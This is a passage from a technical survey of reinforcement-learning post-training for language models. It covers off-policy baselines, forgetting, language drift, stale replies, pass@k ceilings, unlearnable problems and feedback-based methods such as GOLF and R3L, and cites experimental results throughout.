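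In a simplified model where training can adjust every reply's logit independently, the average reward of the stored replies is provably a critical value for the baseline. If the baseline is below this value, training on the stored replies converges to a policy that is at least as good as the one that generated them and still produces a range of different replies. If the baseline is at or above it, the range shrinks abruptly, usually to a single reply.

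Suppose the old model gave a wrong answer with probability 0.5, a correct answer A with probability 0.3 and another correct answer B with probability 0.2. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.5. Arnal and colleagues' formula gives the following end points for training on the stored answers.

| Baseline | Wrong answer | Correct answer A | Correct answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
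| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Training with a baseline of 0 amounts to imitating the correct answers. With a baseline of 0.50, the group average that GRPO would use, the model stops giving answer B even though it is correct. This does no harm on a single question, but a language model uses the same parameters for many questions, and Arnal and colleagues expect the loss of variety to hurt its answers to other questions.

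They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with rewards of +1 and −1 and 8 replies per problem. The replies came from a copy of the model that was updated only every 250 steps. All seven runs with the group average as the baseline collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 kept training stable. For a group with two correct replies out of 8, this changes the advantages from +1.5 and −0.5 to +1.6 and −0.4.

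When every reply in a group is wrong, the shift gives each one an advantage of +0.1, so training makes those wrong replies slightly more likely. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the shift is equivalent to adding some imitation of the model that wrote the replies.

Arnal and colleagues recommend weakening the penalties, while Le Roux and colleagues got their best results with mostly wrong replies. These findings are compatible because TOPR's weights already reduce the penalty on any reply the model has stopped writing. Without such weights, the baseline has to reduce the penalties, and it weakens useful ones along with harmful ones.

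The benefit of a lower baseline also varies between tests. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the method with GRPO under off-policy training on seven mathematics benchmarks. The method averaged 48.4 and GRPO averaged 46.4. The method scored higher on four benchmarks, including MATH-500 (79.2 against 70.2), but lower on AMC23 and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

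### When the good reply loses probability too

The objective of DPO, a preference training method, depends only on how far the better reply in a pair has gained on the worse one. Le Roux and colleagues point out that the objective can therefore improve even as the better reply becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the worse one falls further.

Suppose both replies start at a probability of 0.010, and training lowers the better one to 0.005 and the worse one to 0.0005. The better reply is now 10 times as likely as the worse one, so with $\beta = 1$ the DPO formula gives a preference probability of $10/11 = 0.91$. If training had doubled the better reply's probability and left the worse one unchanged, the formula would give only 0.67. DPO therefore scores the first outcome higher, although the model now writes the better reply half as often. The lost probability has gone to replies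 outside the pair, and the data doesn't show whether those are any good.

When the current model writes the replies, training can penalize a bad reply that has gained probability this way, because the reply will start to appear in the samples. It never appears in a fixed set of pairs. DPO is still less fragile than plain penalties on stored replies, because its update for a pair shrinks as the preference probability approaches 1.

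Penalties can also make good replies less likely even when training doesn't pair them with bad ones. Le Roux and colleagues found that when correct replies were rare in the stored data, training tended to lower the probability of most stored replies, including correct ones. TOPR recovered because it kept correct replies at full weight, while a version that also applied importance weights to correct replies did not recover.

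### Errors that lead to unfamiliar text

On-policy feedback might be better even if off-policy training were perfectly stable. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar and colleagues recommended training a model on its own flawed replies. The theoretical argument is older and comes from research on imitation.

A model that learns from demonstrations is trained only on situations that the demonstrator reached. When it writes on its own, it sometimes makes a mistake the demonstrator would not have made. The text so far is then unlike anything in the demonstrations, so the model is more likely to make another mistake at the next step, a problem known as compounding errors.

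In the worst case, the model never recovers from its first mistake. If it makes that mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step it reaches without error, the probability that step $t$ is wrong is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, or roughly $\varepsilon t$ when $\varepsilon t$ is small. Under the same approximation, a reply of $T$ steps has an average of about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ wrong steps, compared with $\varepsilon T$ if the model recovered immediately each time. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a 100-step reply has an average of 4.9 wrong steps instead of 0.1, and a 1,000-step reply has 368 instead of 1.

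In 2011 Ross and colleagues studied a training method in which the learner acts and an expert labels the correct action in the situations the learner reaches. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites this work as showing that on-policy learning can do better than learning from offline demonstrations, even when the same expert supplies the demonstrations. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models, with the teacher model as the expert.

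A score for a whole reply gives only part of this benefit, because it covers the situations that follow the model's own mistakes but doesn't show what the model should have written there. If the model never recovers from a certain mistake, all its replies containing that mistake get the same low score, so training can only make the mistake itself less common. The worst case is also too pessimistic for reasoning models, which sometimes notice an error and correct it.

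A simpler reason to train on the model's own failures is that eliminating a frequent mistake can raise the success rate more than eliminating a rare one. If a model gives a wrong reply one time in a million, eliminating it can raise the success rate by at most one in a million. Eliminating a wrong reply that it gives half the time could raise the rate by as much as 50 percentage points.

This reasoning assumes that a penalty affects only the reply it targets. But training on one reply also changes related ones, so a model can still learn from another model's mistakes, as happened with the convincing wrong solutions in Di and colleagues' experiment.

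### Xu and colleagues' comparison

Xu and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle whether their claim about tailored feedback is right. They trained LLaMA2-chat-13b, a 2023 model, on written feedback. The offline version of the training used 1,317 existing judgments of replies that the model had not written. In the online version, the model replied to 1,000 new prompts in each round, and GPT-4 judged the replies. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

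| Training | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.09 | 45.44 |
| Offline, 1,317 judgments | 90.73 | 52.58 |
| Online, round 1 | 89.75 | 50.56 |
| Online, round 2 | 90.23 | 51.67 |
| Online, round 3 | 91.04 | 52.69 |
| Online, round 4 | 91.68 | 52.56 |
| Online, round 5 | 90.68 | 52.96 |

In the paper's figures, the first online round scored 0.98 points below offline training on AlpacaEval and 2.02 below it on TruthfulQA. Only the third round was ahead on both tests, by 0.31 and 0.11 points, after 3,000 judgments in total. These results contradict the paper's text, according to which the first round beat offline training on both, showing that model-specific judgments are more effective.

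The first round scored lower than the offline version, but it had about a quarter fewer judgments, and the prompts and the source of the judgments also differed. The lower scores therefore don't show that tailored feedback is worse. A fair test would have the same judge assess equal numbers of replies to the same prompts, changing only which model wrote them. The results show that a model can keep improving for several rounds on feedback about its own replies, and that the improvement eventually stops.

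### Learning a new task without losing old skills

There is better evidence for another benefit, which is that a model trained on its own replies forgets less of what it could already do. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either demonstrations or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as programming and general knowledge.

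Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared reinforcement learning with training on demonstrations at equal performance on the new task. With reinforcement learning, the old skills stayed nearly unchanged as the new one improved. With demonstrations, the old skills declined, most severely in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task brought a sharp drop. The pattern was similar when the researchers trained a robot-control model to pick up a can.

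The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on this divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), whichever method produced the model. In the language model experiments, it explained 71%.

Unlike training on demonstrations, GRPO uses the model's own replies and penalizes wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the chemistry questions.

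| Method | Who writes the replies | Penalizes wrong replies? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Low |
| Policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 | The current model | No | Low |
| Training on demonstrations | An external source | No | High |
| SimPO, a preference method related to DPO | An external source | Yes | High |

The source of the replies, not the penalties, explained the reduction in forgetting. This contradicts a 2025 paper in which Lai and colleagues attributed the reduction to learning from negative examples. The four-way comparison covers only one task and one model, but it isolates the effect of the replies' source far better than Xu and colleagues' experiment.

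The likely reason is that sampling from the model and keeping the correct replies changes the distribution as little as possible. In the example with two correct answers, keeping only the correct ones turns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is $\log 2 = 0.69$, the minimum for a policy that is always correct. Training on demonstrations that always give answer B would produce an equally accurate policy with a divergence of $\log 5 = 1.61$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy gradient converges to the closest fully successful policy. They use the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, but in the image experiment the two directions predicted it almost equally well.

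Training on demonstrations can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the model least, and a model trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Training on the output of a model that had already been through reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore comes from staying close to what the model already does. Training on the model's own replies is a convenient way to do this, especially when nobody can calculate the ideal demonstrations.

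### Drifting away from human language

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that staying close to the starting model may or may not keep a model's writing readable, depending on the task. When training rewards only a correct final answer, the objective does not require the workings to be readable. They prove that such training permits unlimited drift from human language, whereas training on demonstrations of the workings keeps the drift within a fixed bound.

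The theorem covers any sequence of models that the reward allows, meaning any in which expected reward never falls. It doesn't account for each policy gradient update starting from what the model already writes. Sullivan and Koller accept that reinforcement learning tends towards solutions near the starting model. They suggest that drift occurs when there is no such solution and training has to discover new behaviour.

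The test used three small base models and GSM8K problems. Other language models were given the first part of each worked solution, without the question, and predicted the final answer. The workings counted as more legible the more often these predictions matched the answer the original model went on to give.

Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B could solve almost none of the problems at first, and reinforcement learning left their workings less legible than training on demonstrations did, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B could already solve many of the problems, and its workings were about equally legible after either method. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving its answer instead of inventing further questions.

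Repeated runs also diverged. For Llama and Gemma, versions trained by reinforcement learning from different random seeds were worse at following one another's reasoning than versions trained on demonstrations were. This matters for supervising a model by having a similar model read its reasoning.

The pattern fits Sullivan and Koller's explanation, but three models and one dataset are weak evidence for it. The demonstrations also contained readable workings for the models to copy, which gave training on them an advantage in legibility. The result still limits what one can infer from *RL's Razor*. Training a model on its own replies favours solutions near the starting model, but if the model can't yet solve the task, even the nearest solution may be far away.

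### How stale the replies can be

In large training runs, the replies always come from a somewhat older version of the model than the one being trained, partly because long replies take time to write. Arnal and colleagues note that a reward can also take minutes or hours when it depends on running code, completing a task on the web or getting a person's opinion. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) adds that finished replies can go stale while they wait in a pool, and that in some systems different parts of the same reply come from different versions of the model.

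Slightly stale replies lose little of the benefit of on-policy feedback, because a model that is a few small updates old makes mostly the same mistakes as the current one. The practical danger is unstable training, which depends on how far the model has moved as well as how many updates have passed. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) therefore treats collapse as a function of both staleness and learning rate. It studies ordinary GRPO with clipping and a KL penalty but no further correction for old replies. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at a staleness of 32, it identifies learning rates below the collapse boundary and checks each in 500-step runs with three random seeds.

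There is thus no single limit on how stale the replies can be. Arnal and colleagues observed collapses with a much longer delay, up to 250 steps, and a method that used neither importance weights nor a KL penalty. Le Roux and colleagues warn that even PPO, with its clipping, can become brittle after more than a handful of updates on the same replies.

Most corrections use some form of importance weight and differ in how they control its variance. CISPO limits the weight of each token. GSPO takes a length-adjusted average over the reply before clipping, so a 1,000-token reply with a ratio of 1.01 per token gets a ratio of 1.01 instead of 21,000. M2PO leaves out the tokens with the most extreme ratios until the average squared weight falls below a threshold. The method in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* rejects some stale replies before training, and how many it rejects depends on how full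 the pool is.

Stale replies can also upset the balance between rewards and penalties. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that advantages in a group sum to zero so that rewards and penalties offset each other, but that this works only if the replies have similar probabilities per token. Suppose a correct reply has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1, and the current model gives each token of the correct reply a probability of 0.8 and each token of the wrong one 0.3. Each token of the correct reply then gets an upward push of 0.2, while each token of the wrong one gets a downward push of 0.7.

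Correcting the token ratios may still leave an outdated advantage. Suppose the old model reached a correct answer from a half-finished solution 20% of the time, while the current model does so 60% of the time. An estimate based on the old model's stored continuations would then be too low for the current model. *COPC* (2026) corrects both the ratios and the advantage estimates. In tests on search and on mathematics with tools, training remained stable even when the replies were substantially out of date, and each training step ran 1.7 times as fast as with PPO that waits for fresh replies.

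These corrections are meant to keep training stable and produce high scores on the new task. Whether they also preserve the model's old skills is less clear, because Shenfeld and colleagues did not test methods that keep generating replies but train on slightly old ones.

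## What the model never tries

Training on the model's own replies helps keep the updates stable and limits forgetting, but a score can only rank replies the model happened to write. Replies that the model avoids are therefore also missing from its training. Suppose the reward for a programming task is the share of unit tests passed, and all 8 replies use the same slow algorithm and pass 6 or 7 tests out of 10. The update makes the programs that passed 7 tests more likely. A faster algorithm would pass all 10, but the scores contain no information about it, whereas a demonstration or a one-sentence comment could provide that information.

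### Groups without a signal

Under GRPO, a group in which every reply earns the same score produces no update. If each of $G$ replies is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where the first term covers groups that are entirely correct and the second covers groups that are entirely wrong.

| Success rate $p$ | 8 replies | 64 replies | 512 replies |
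|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 94% | 60% |

The formula is symmetric, so training wastes as many groups on a problem the model solves 99% of the time as on one it solves 1% of the time. The waste matters more on the hard problem, because the model has more to learn there.

A training run usually goes through each problem several times. With 20 passes and 8 replies per pass, the model writes 160 replies to each problem. If its success rate stays at 1%, the chance that at least one of them is correct is 80%, but at 0.1% it is only 15%.

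If the developer scores wrong replies −1 and doesn't subtract the group average, a group in which every reply is wrong still updates the model, but the update only penalizes those replies.

### The case for a ceiling

If training only strengthens replies the model already samples, the trained model may never do more than its starting version could with enough tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k at large $k$. If RLVR taught new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the starting model misses even in hundreds of tries.

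The researchers compared four starting models, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama with 8 billion, with the same models after RLVR training. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models scored higher when allowed few tries, but the starting models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results.

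The researchers also followed a single GRPO run on competition problems, 2,000 for training and 821 for testing. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | Test problems, 1 try | Test problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
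| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-try accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, yet the model ended up solving about 58 fewer of them in 256 tries.

A starting model could already solve most of the problems that its trained version could solve. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model had missed and missed four that the starting model had solved. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting model at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that the abilities of RLVR models are bounded by those of their starting models, while distillation from a teacher can add new ones.

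*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still defends this view, arguing that RLVR without outside help with exploration mainly changes the probabilities of replies that the model already samples.

### Impossible replies and rare ones

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model can in principle produce any finite reply, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of tries. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, producing one particular 200-token reply at random would take about $10^{901}$ tries on average.

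In practice, a ceiling can only mean that correct replies are too rare to turn up. Training can make these already possible replies common, but it usually has to sample one first. Whether a reply is too rare depends on how many tries the model gets, so a problem that looks unsolvable in an evaluation can still be learnable in training. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 160 training replies would have an 85% chance of including a correct one.

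Sampling settings can make some replies impossible. Yue and colleagues evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a total of 95%. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The temperature changes these to about 0.975 and 0.025, and top-p then removes the second token. In training, at a temperature of 1, the model would draw that token one time in ten. Yue and colleagues chose a low temperature because both kinds of model performed best with it, but it hides some of what the starting model can write.

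### What pass@k misses

Guessing also does well when $k$ is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of the replies are correct. With τ set to 10%, random guessing on AIME would score almost zero.

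Guessing does not explain the results of Yue and colleagues. They read the starting model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. A program is also very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, and the starting models overtook the trained ones on programming problems too.

A more serious objection comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They argue that pass@256 can fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. For a problem with success rate $p$, pass@k and its slope are

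$$1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

At $k=256$ and $p = 1/8$, pass@k is already 1 to fourteen decimal places, and its slope in $p$ is about $4 \times 10^{-13}$. Further training on such a problem can't raise the score, but it can narrow the model's range of solutions and so lower the score on other problems. In standard training, most updates come from problems where at least one of 8 replies is correct, so they can lower pass@256 but not raise it.

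The researchers looked for hidden gains by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes, following the setup of Zhu and colleagues. They tested it on three other benchmarks with a total of 976 problems, 265 of which the starting model had failed to solve in 256 tries each. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model had solved.

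Some of the apparent gains are probably luck. Of the 70 problems, 43 had a single correct reply in 256. If the success rate on a problem hasn't changed, a lone success is as likely to fall in the second evaluation as in the first. Only 3 of the 70 had five or more correct replies. If a problem has exactly five successes across both evaluations and its success rate hasn't changed, the chance that all five fall in the second is about 3%. With nearly a thousand problems, a few such cases could still be chance. The losses are better supported, since the starting model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

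Yuan and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the training itself. They updated the model only on problems whose 8 replies were all wrong. Each reply scored −1, so training consisted only of penalties, yet pass@256 rose above the starting model's on both of the harder benchmarks they tested. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256. The penalties may have worked because many of the all-wrong problems were not very hard. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time gets all 8 replies wrong in 66% of groups, and on such a problem a good alternative may be almost as likely as the wrong reply.

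The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to groups of replies that are all wrong and skips problems the model solves in four or more of 8 tries. The model trained this way solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems in 256 tries, against 16 for the starting model, but on the other three benchmarks it was ahead by at most 0.4 points. These figures come from one run per method, so they are better evidence that the method prevents losses than that it adds abilities. The method also lowered single-try accuracy somewhat compared with GRPO, scoring 37.1% on OlympiadBench against GRPO's 39.6%.

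Stopping training earlier would have avoided part of the drop in pass@256. Between the 5th and the 20th pass of standard training, average single-try accuracy on the two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern on MATH-500, where pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% in the first 150 steps, then fell to 95.4% by step 450.

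### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

Another objection to the ceiling is that most experiments train briefly on mathematics, which the starting models have already practised heavily. ProRL, a training method from Nvidia, trains for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. Wu and colleagues compared a ProRL model with its starting model on 3,404 questions, allowing up to 16,384 tries on some tasks. The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Of those 48, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the idea that unfamiliar tasks leave more room for discovery.

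ProRL's advantage over the starting model varied widely by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised single-try accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 tries both models solved every puzzle. On a task that involves counting the total number of legs in a group of animals, ProRL scored 28% with one try and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 tries the starting model reached 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other tasks, including another graph-colouring variant, ProRL kept its lead at every number of tries tested.

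All eight trained models in the main comparison lost more questions than they gained. The margins were small for the strongest models. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 8 questions and lost 23 out of 2,950. The ProRL comparison is harder to interpret because its starting model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so some of the starting model's "existing" abilities had come from reinforcement learning in another model.

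*Table-R1* (2025) reports a clear gain in pass@k on questions about tables, but only up to 32 tries. The starting models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed more tries than that to catch up with the trained models.

Better reliability can in principle produce a new ability. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time completes the whole task about once in a million tries. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) cites two 2025 studies that support this possibility. In one, models learned basic skills from demonstrations and then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. In the other, models learned to solve problems they had initially never solved, once the reward was fine-grained enough to guide them.

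On the benchmarks in these experiments, RLVR mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do, and the problems they lost the ability to solve usually outnumbered the ones they gained. These results don't establish a fixed limit. The largest model that Yue and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters, and the 2026 experiments of Yuan and colleagues used 7 billion, so neither provides much evidence about far larger training runs. Reliability is also more useful than the pass@k curves suggest, because a correct reply among 2,048 helps only someone who can tell which one it is.

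### When a correct reply changes nothing

In May 2026, Chen, He and Zhao reported that some problems stay unsolved even when the model does write correct replies to them. They trained three small models on mathematics problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model wrote at least one correct reply during training but solved the problem less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and counted a problem as unlearnable or learned only if all three runs agreed.

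| Outcome | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% |
| No correct reply in at least one run | 23.5% | 37.7% | 47.2% |

The rarity of correct replies alone does not seem to explain why some problems were unlearnable. To test this, the researchers sampled 32 replies per problem and kept one correct and seven wrong ones, reusing stored correct replies when necessary. Performance still improved on the learnable problems, though more slowly, but not on the unlearnable ones. Training the smallest model on only the unlearnable problems, with groups of 64 replies, also brought no meaningful improvement.

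The half-billion-parameter model also failed to learn these problems when the researchers fine-tuned it on correct solutions from a model 14 times its size. Loosening the clipping and removing the KL penalty made no difference. The updates from correct and wrong replies did not cancel each other out.

The researchers computed the gradient from each problem's correct replies and compared it with the gradients from other problems. Easy problems had similar gradients, so progress on one tended to help with the rest. Each unlearnable problem had a gradient unlike almost any other, even those from new problems that differed from it only in the numbers.

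Many of the correct answers also came from bad reasoning. One problem asked for the volume of a region in space, which is 32. The model described the region as a flat square with an area of 256, multiplied by 1/8 for no valid reason, and got 32. The checker marked the reply correct, so training made this faulty reasoning more likely, which doesn't help on any other problem and may not even help on the same one.

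Lucky answers can't be the whole explanation, since solutions from the larger model didn't help. Chen, He and Zhao suggest that the model represents these problems badly and that RLVR comes too late to repair this. They found that extra training on 20 billion tokens before reinforcement learning made the gradients of difficult problems more similar to those of other problems, but they did not test whether the model could then learn the difficult ones. The models are also small, and one with half a billion parameters may lack the capacity for some competition problems. The result still shows that getting one correct reply into the group is not always enough.

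### More samples and easier problems

The simplest way to find rare correct replies is to sample more. Yue and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 32 and saw slightly better coverage at large $k$, but the starting model still overtook the trained one. They also tested DAPO, which keeps sampling until it has enough groups with both correct and wrong replies. It needed three to six times as many replies per batch as the other algorithms and had slightly higher single-try accuracy on the training problems and MATH-500, but its coverage was no better. The computing power needed grows in proportion to the number of replies. If each reply succeeds with probability $p$, a developer needs about $3/p$ replies for a 95% chance of at least one success, which is 300 replies at a success rate of 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%.

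Starting with easier problems is more efficient if the skills carry over. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 0.1% to 5%, the share of groups of 8 replies that give no training signal falls from 99% to 66%. But the developer spends some training time on problems that teach the model little in themselves, and the skills may not carry over. Chen, He and Zhao first trained a model without the unlearnable problems until it stopped improving, then added them. The model did no better on them than before, and its accuracy on validation problems dropped at the switch.

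They also had GPT-5 write similar problems and break the unlearnable ones into subproblems. The model learned the subproblems even faster than ordinary learnable problems, but that barely helped it solve the original problems. Reliable steps did not produce a solution here, although the arithmetic of the 20-step task gave reason to hope they would.

### Partial solutions and demonstrations

A hint or partial solution leaves the model less to find by itself. Suppose a solution depends on five decisions and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. Its success rate is 0.24%, and a group of 8 replies contains a correct one only 2% of the time. If the prompt supplies the first three decisions, the success rate rises to 9% and the chance of a correct reply in the group rises to 53%. But someone must know how the solution begins, and the model practises from a starting point it won't have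 in use. A developer has to withdraw the hints eventually, or the model may never learn to make the first three decisions.

A demonstration can instead go straight into the group. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes LUFFY, a 2025 method that adds expert demonstrations to the model's own replies. If a correct demonstration replaces one reply in an all-wrong group, GRPO gives it a large advantage because it is the only correct reply there. The group then provides a training signal, which moves the model toward a reply it might never have written.

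Adding demonstrations means that training is no longer fully on-policy. A demonstration may consist of tokens to which the current model assigns very low probability, and imitating outside text carries a greater risk of forgetting. The demonstrations must also come from an expert or a stronger model.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways to measure what demonstrations can add. Training on demonstrations maintained or increased the number of problems the model solved within 256 tries on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning with DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one try (40.8% against 36.0%), but training on demonstrations scored higher with 256 tries (66.9% against 55.2%). Mixing the two methods is an attempt to get both advantages.

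### Reflecting and retrying

A model can sometimes produce a better example itself if it learns what went wrong. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) describes such a method, mainly for tasks that take many turns, such as shopping on a website. The model first makes ordinary attempts. It then reads each attempt with any error messages or other feedback, writes a diagnosis and names the turn where the trouble began. If the attempt did not fully succeed, the model restarts from that turn with the diagnosis in its prompt.

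The training data joins the original beginning to the new ending and leaves out the diagnosis, so the model has to learn to take the better path without being told about the mistake. The model gets no update from the turns before the restart, because both attempts share them.

Retries use half of the samples, so a group of 8 has only 4 ordinary attempts. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of those 4 succeeds is 4%, compared with 8% for 8 ordinary attempts. If the diagnosis raises the success rate of the 4 retries to 10%, the chance of at least one success in the group rises to 37%. If the diagnosis is useless, the method has used half its samples on poor restarts.

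The retries are also off-policy, since the model wrote them with guidance that is missing from the training prompt. R3L deals with this by giving any attempt with the maximum reward an advantage of 3, rather than by using importance weights or a KL penalty. Shi and colleagues intend this to stop failures from dominating hard groups, but with right-or-wrong rewards the effect is weakest in those groups. In a group of 8 with one success, the advantage of that success rises only from 2.65 to 3, while in a group with seven successes, the advantage of each success rises from 0.38 to 3.

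Shi and colleagues report relative improvements of 5% to 52% over other methods on mathematics and three simulated environments. A 52% relative gain could be a rise from 10% to 15.2% or from 50% to 76%, so the range alone does not show how many more tasks the model completed.

### Pooling failed attempts

In GOLF, a method that Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, a judge model scores and critiques each reply in a group. The model being trained then receives all the group's failed replies and their critiques in a single prompt and writes a new group of replies. Different failures may contain different useful parts, which the model can combine. Training rewards the model for these refinements as well as for its ordinary replies, so it also gets better at using criticism.

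By default, GOLF adds a refinement to the original group only if the group's average reward is below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of replies. With rewards of 0 and 1, this happens only when every reply failed. GOLF then replaces a random failed reply with one successful refinement. If no refinement succeeds, the original group still has no signal.

The model saw the critiques when it wrote the refinement, so some of the refinement's tokens may be very unlikely without them. If a token's probability was 0.5 with the critiques and is 0.005 without them, its ratio $u$ is 0.01, and ordinary importance weighting would shrink its update a hundredfold. GOLF replaces $u$ with $u/(u+0.1)$, which gives this token's update the same weight as that of a token whose probability does not depend on the critiques. This helps the model learn unfamiliar steps but makes the estimate of the policy gradient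 less faithful.

Huang and colleagues tested GOLF on chat and creative writing, where no answer key exists. A large Qwen model scored and criticized the replies during training, and GPT-4o judged the trained models on the benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 50.19 across six scores when trained with GOLF, compared with 40.92 when trained with the best competing method, which used critiques of individual replies. GOLF's lead was smaller for Qwen-3-8B, at 69.26 to 67.08.

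GOLF's Llama average may be too high. It includes a score of 69.67 on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for reply length, 61% above the 43.19 of a baseline trained on scores alone. But according to the paper's text, GOLF beats that baseline by only 12.7% on the same test. If the text is right, GOLF's score is about 48.7, its average falls to 46.7, and its lead over the best competing method shrinks from 9.3 points to 5.8.

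Measured in training steps, GOLF also learned about 2.2 times as fast as the baseline trained on scores alone. On AlpacaEval, for example, it matched the baseline's final score after 80 steps. Each GOLF step involves writing a second group of replies and a critique of every failure, so the saving in computing power is smaller and may disappear. Huang and colleagues report higher pass@k on mathematics problems than with GRPO, which suggests that the refinements do more than make familiar solutions more reliable.

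## What a single number leaves out

People often complain that when a model is trained on scores, one number per reply contains too little information. This complaint combines several claims that need separate tests. A score may carry too few bits. It may cover so much text that it doesn't show which part earned it, or be the same for quite different faults. It may also combine goals that conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless.

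### How many bits a score carries

The average information in a pass-or-fail score is the entropy of its two outcomes. It is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. It falls because another failure adds little information when the model nearly always fails the problem.

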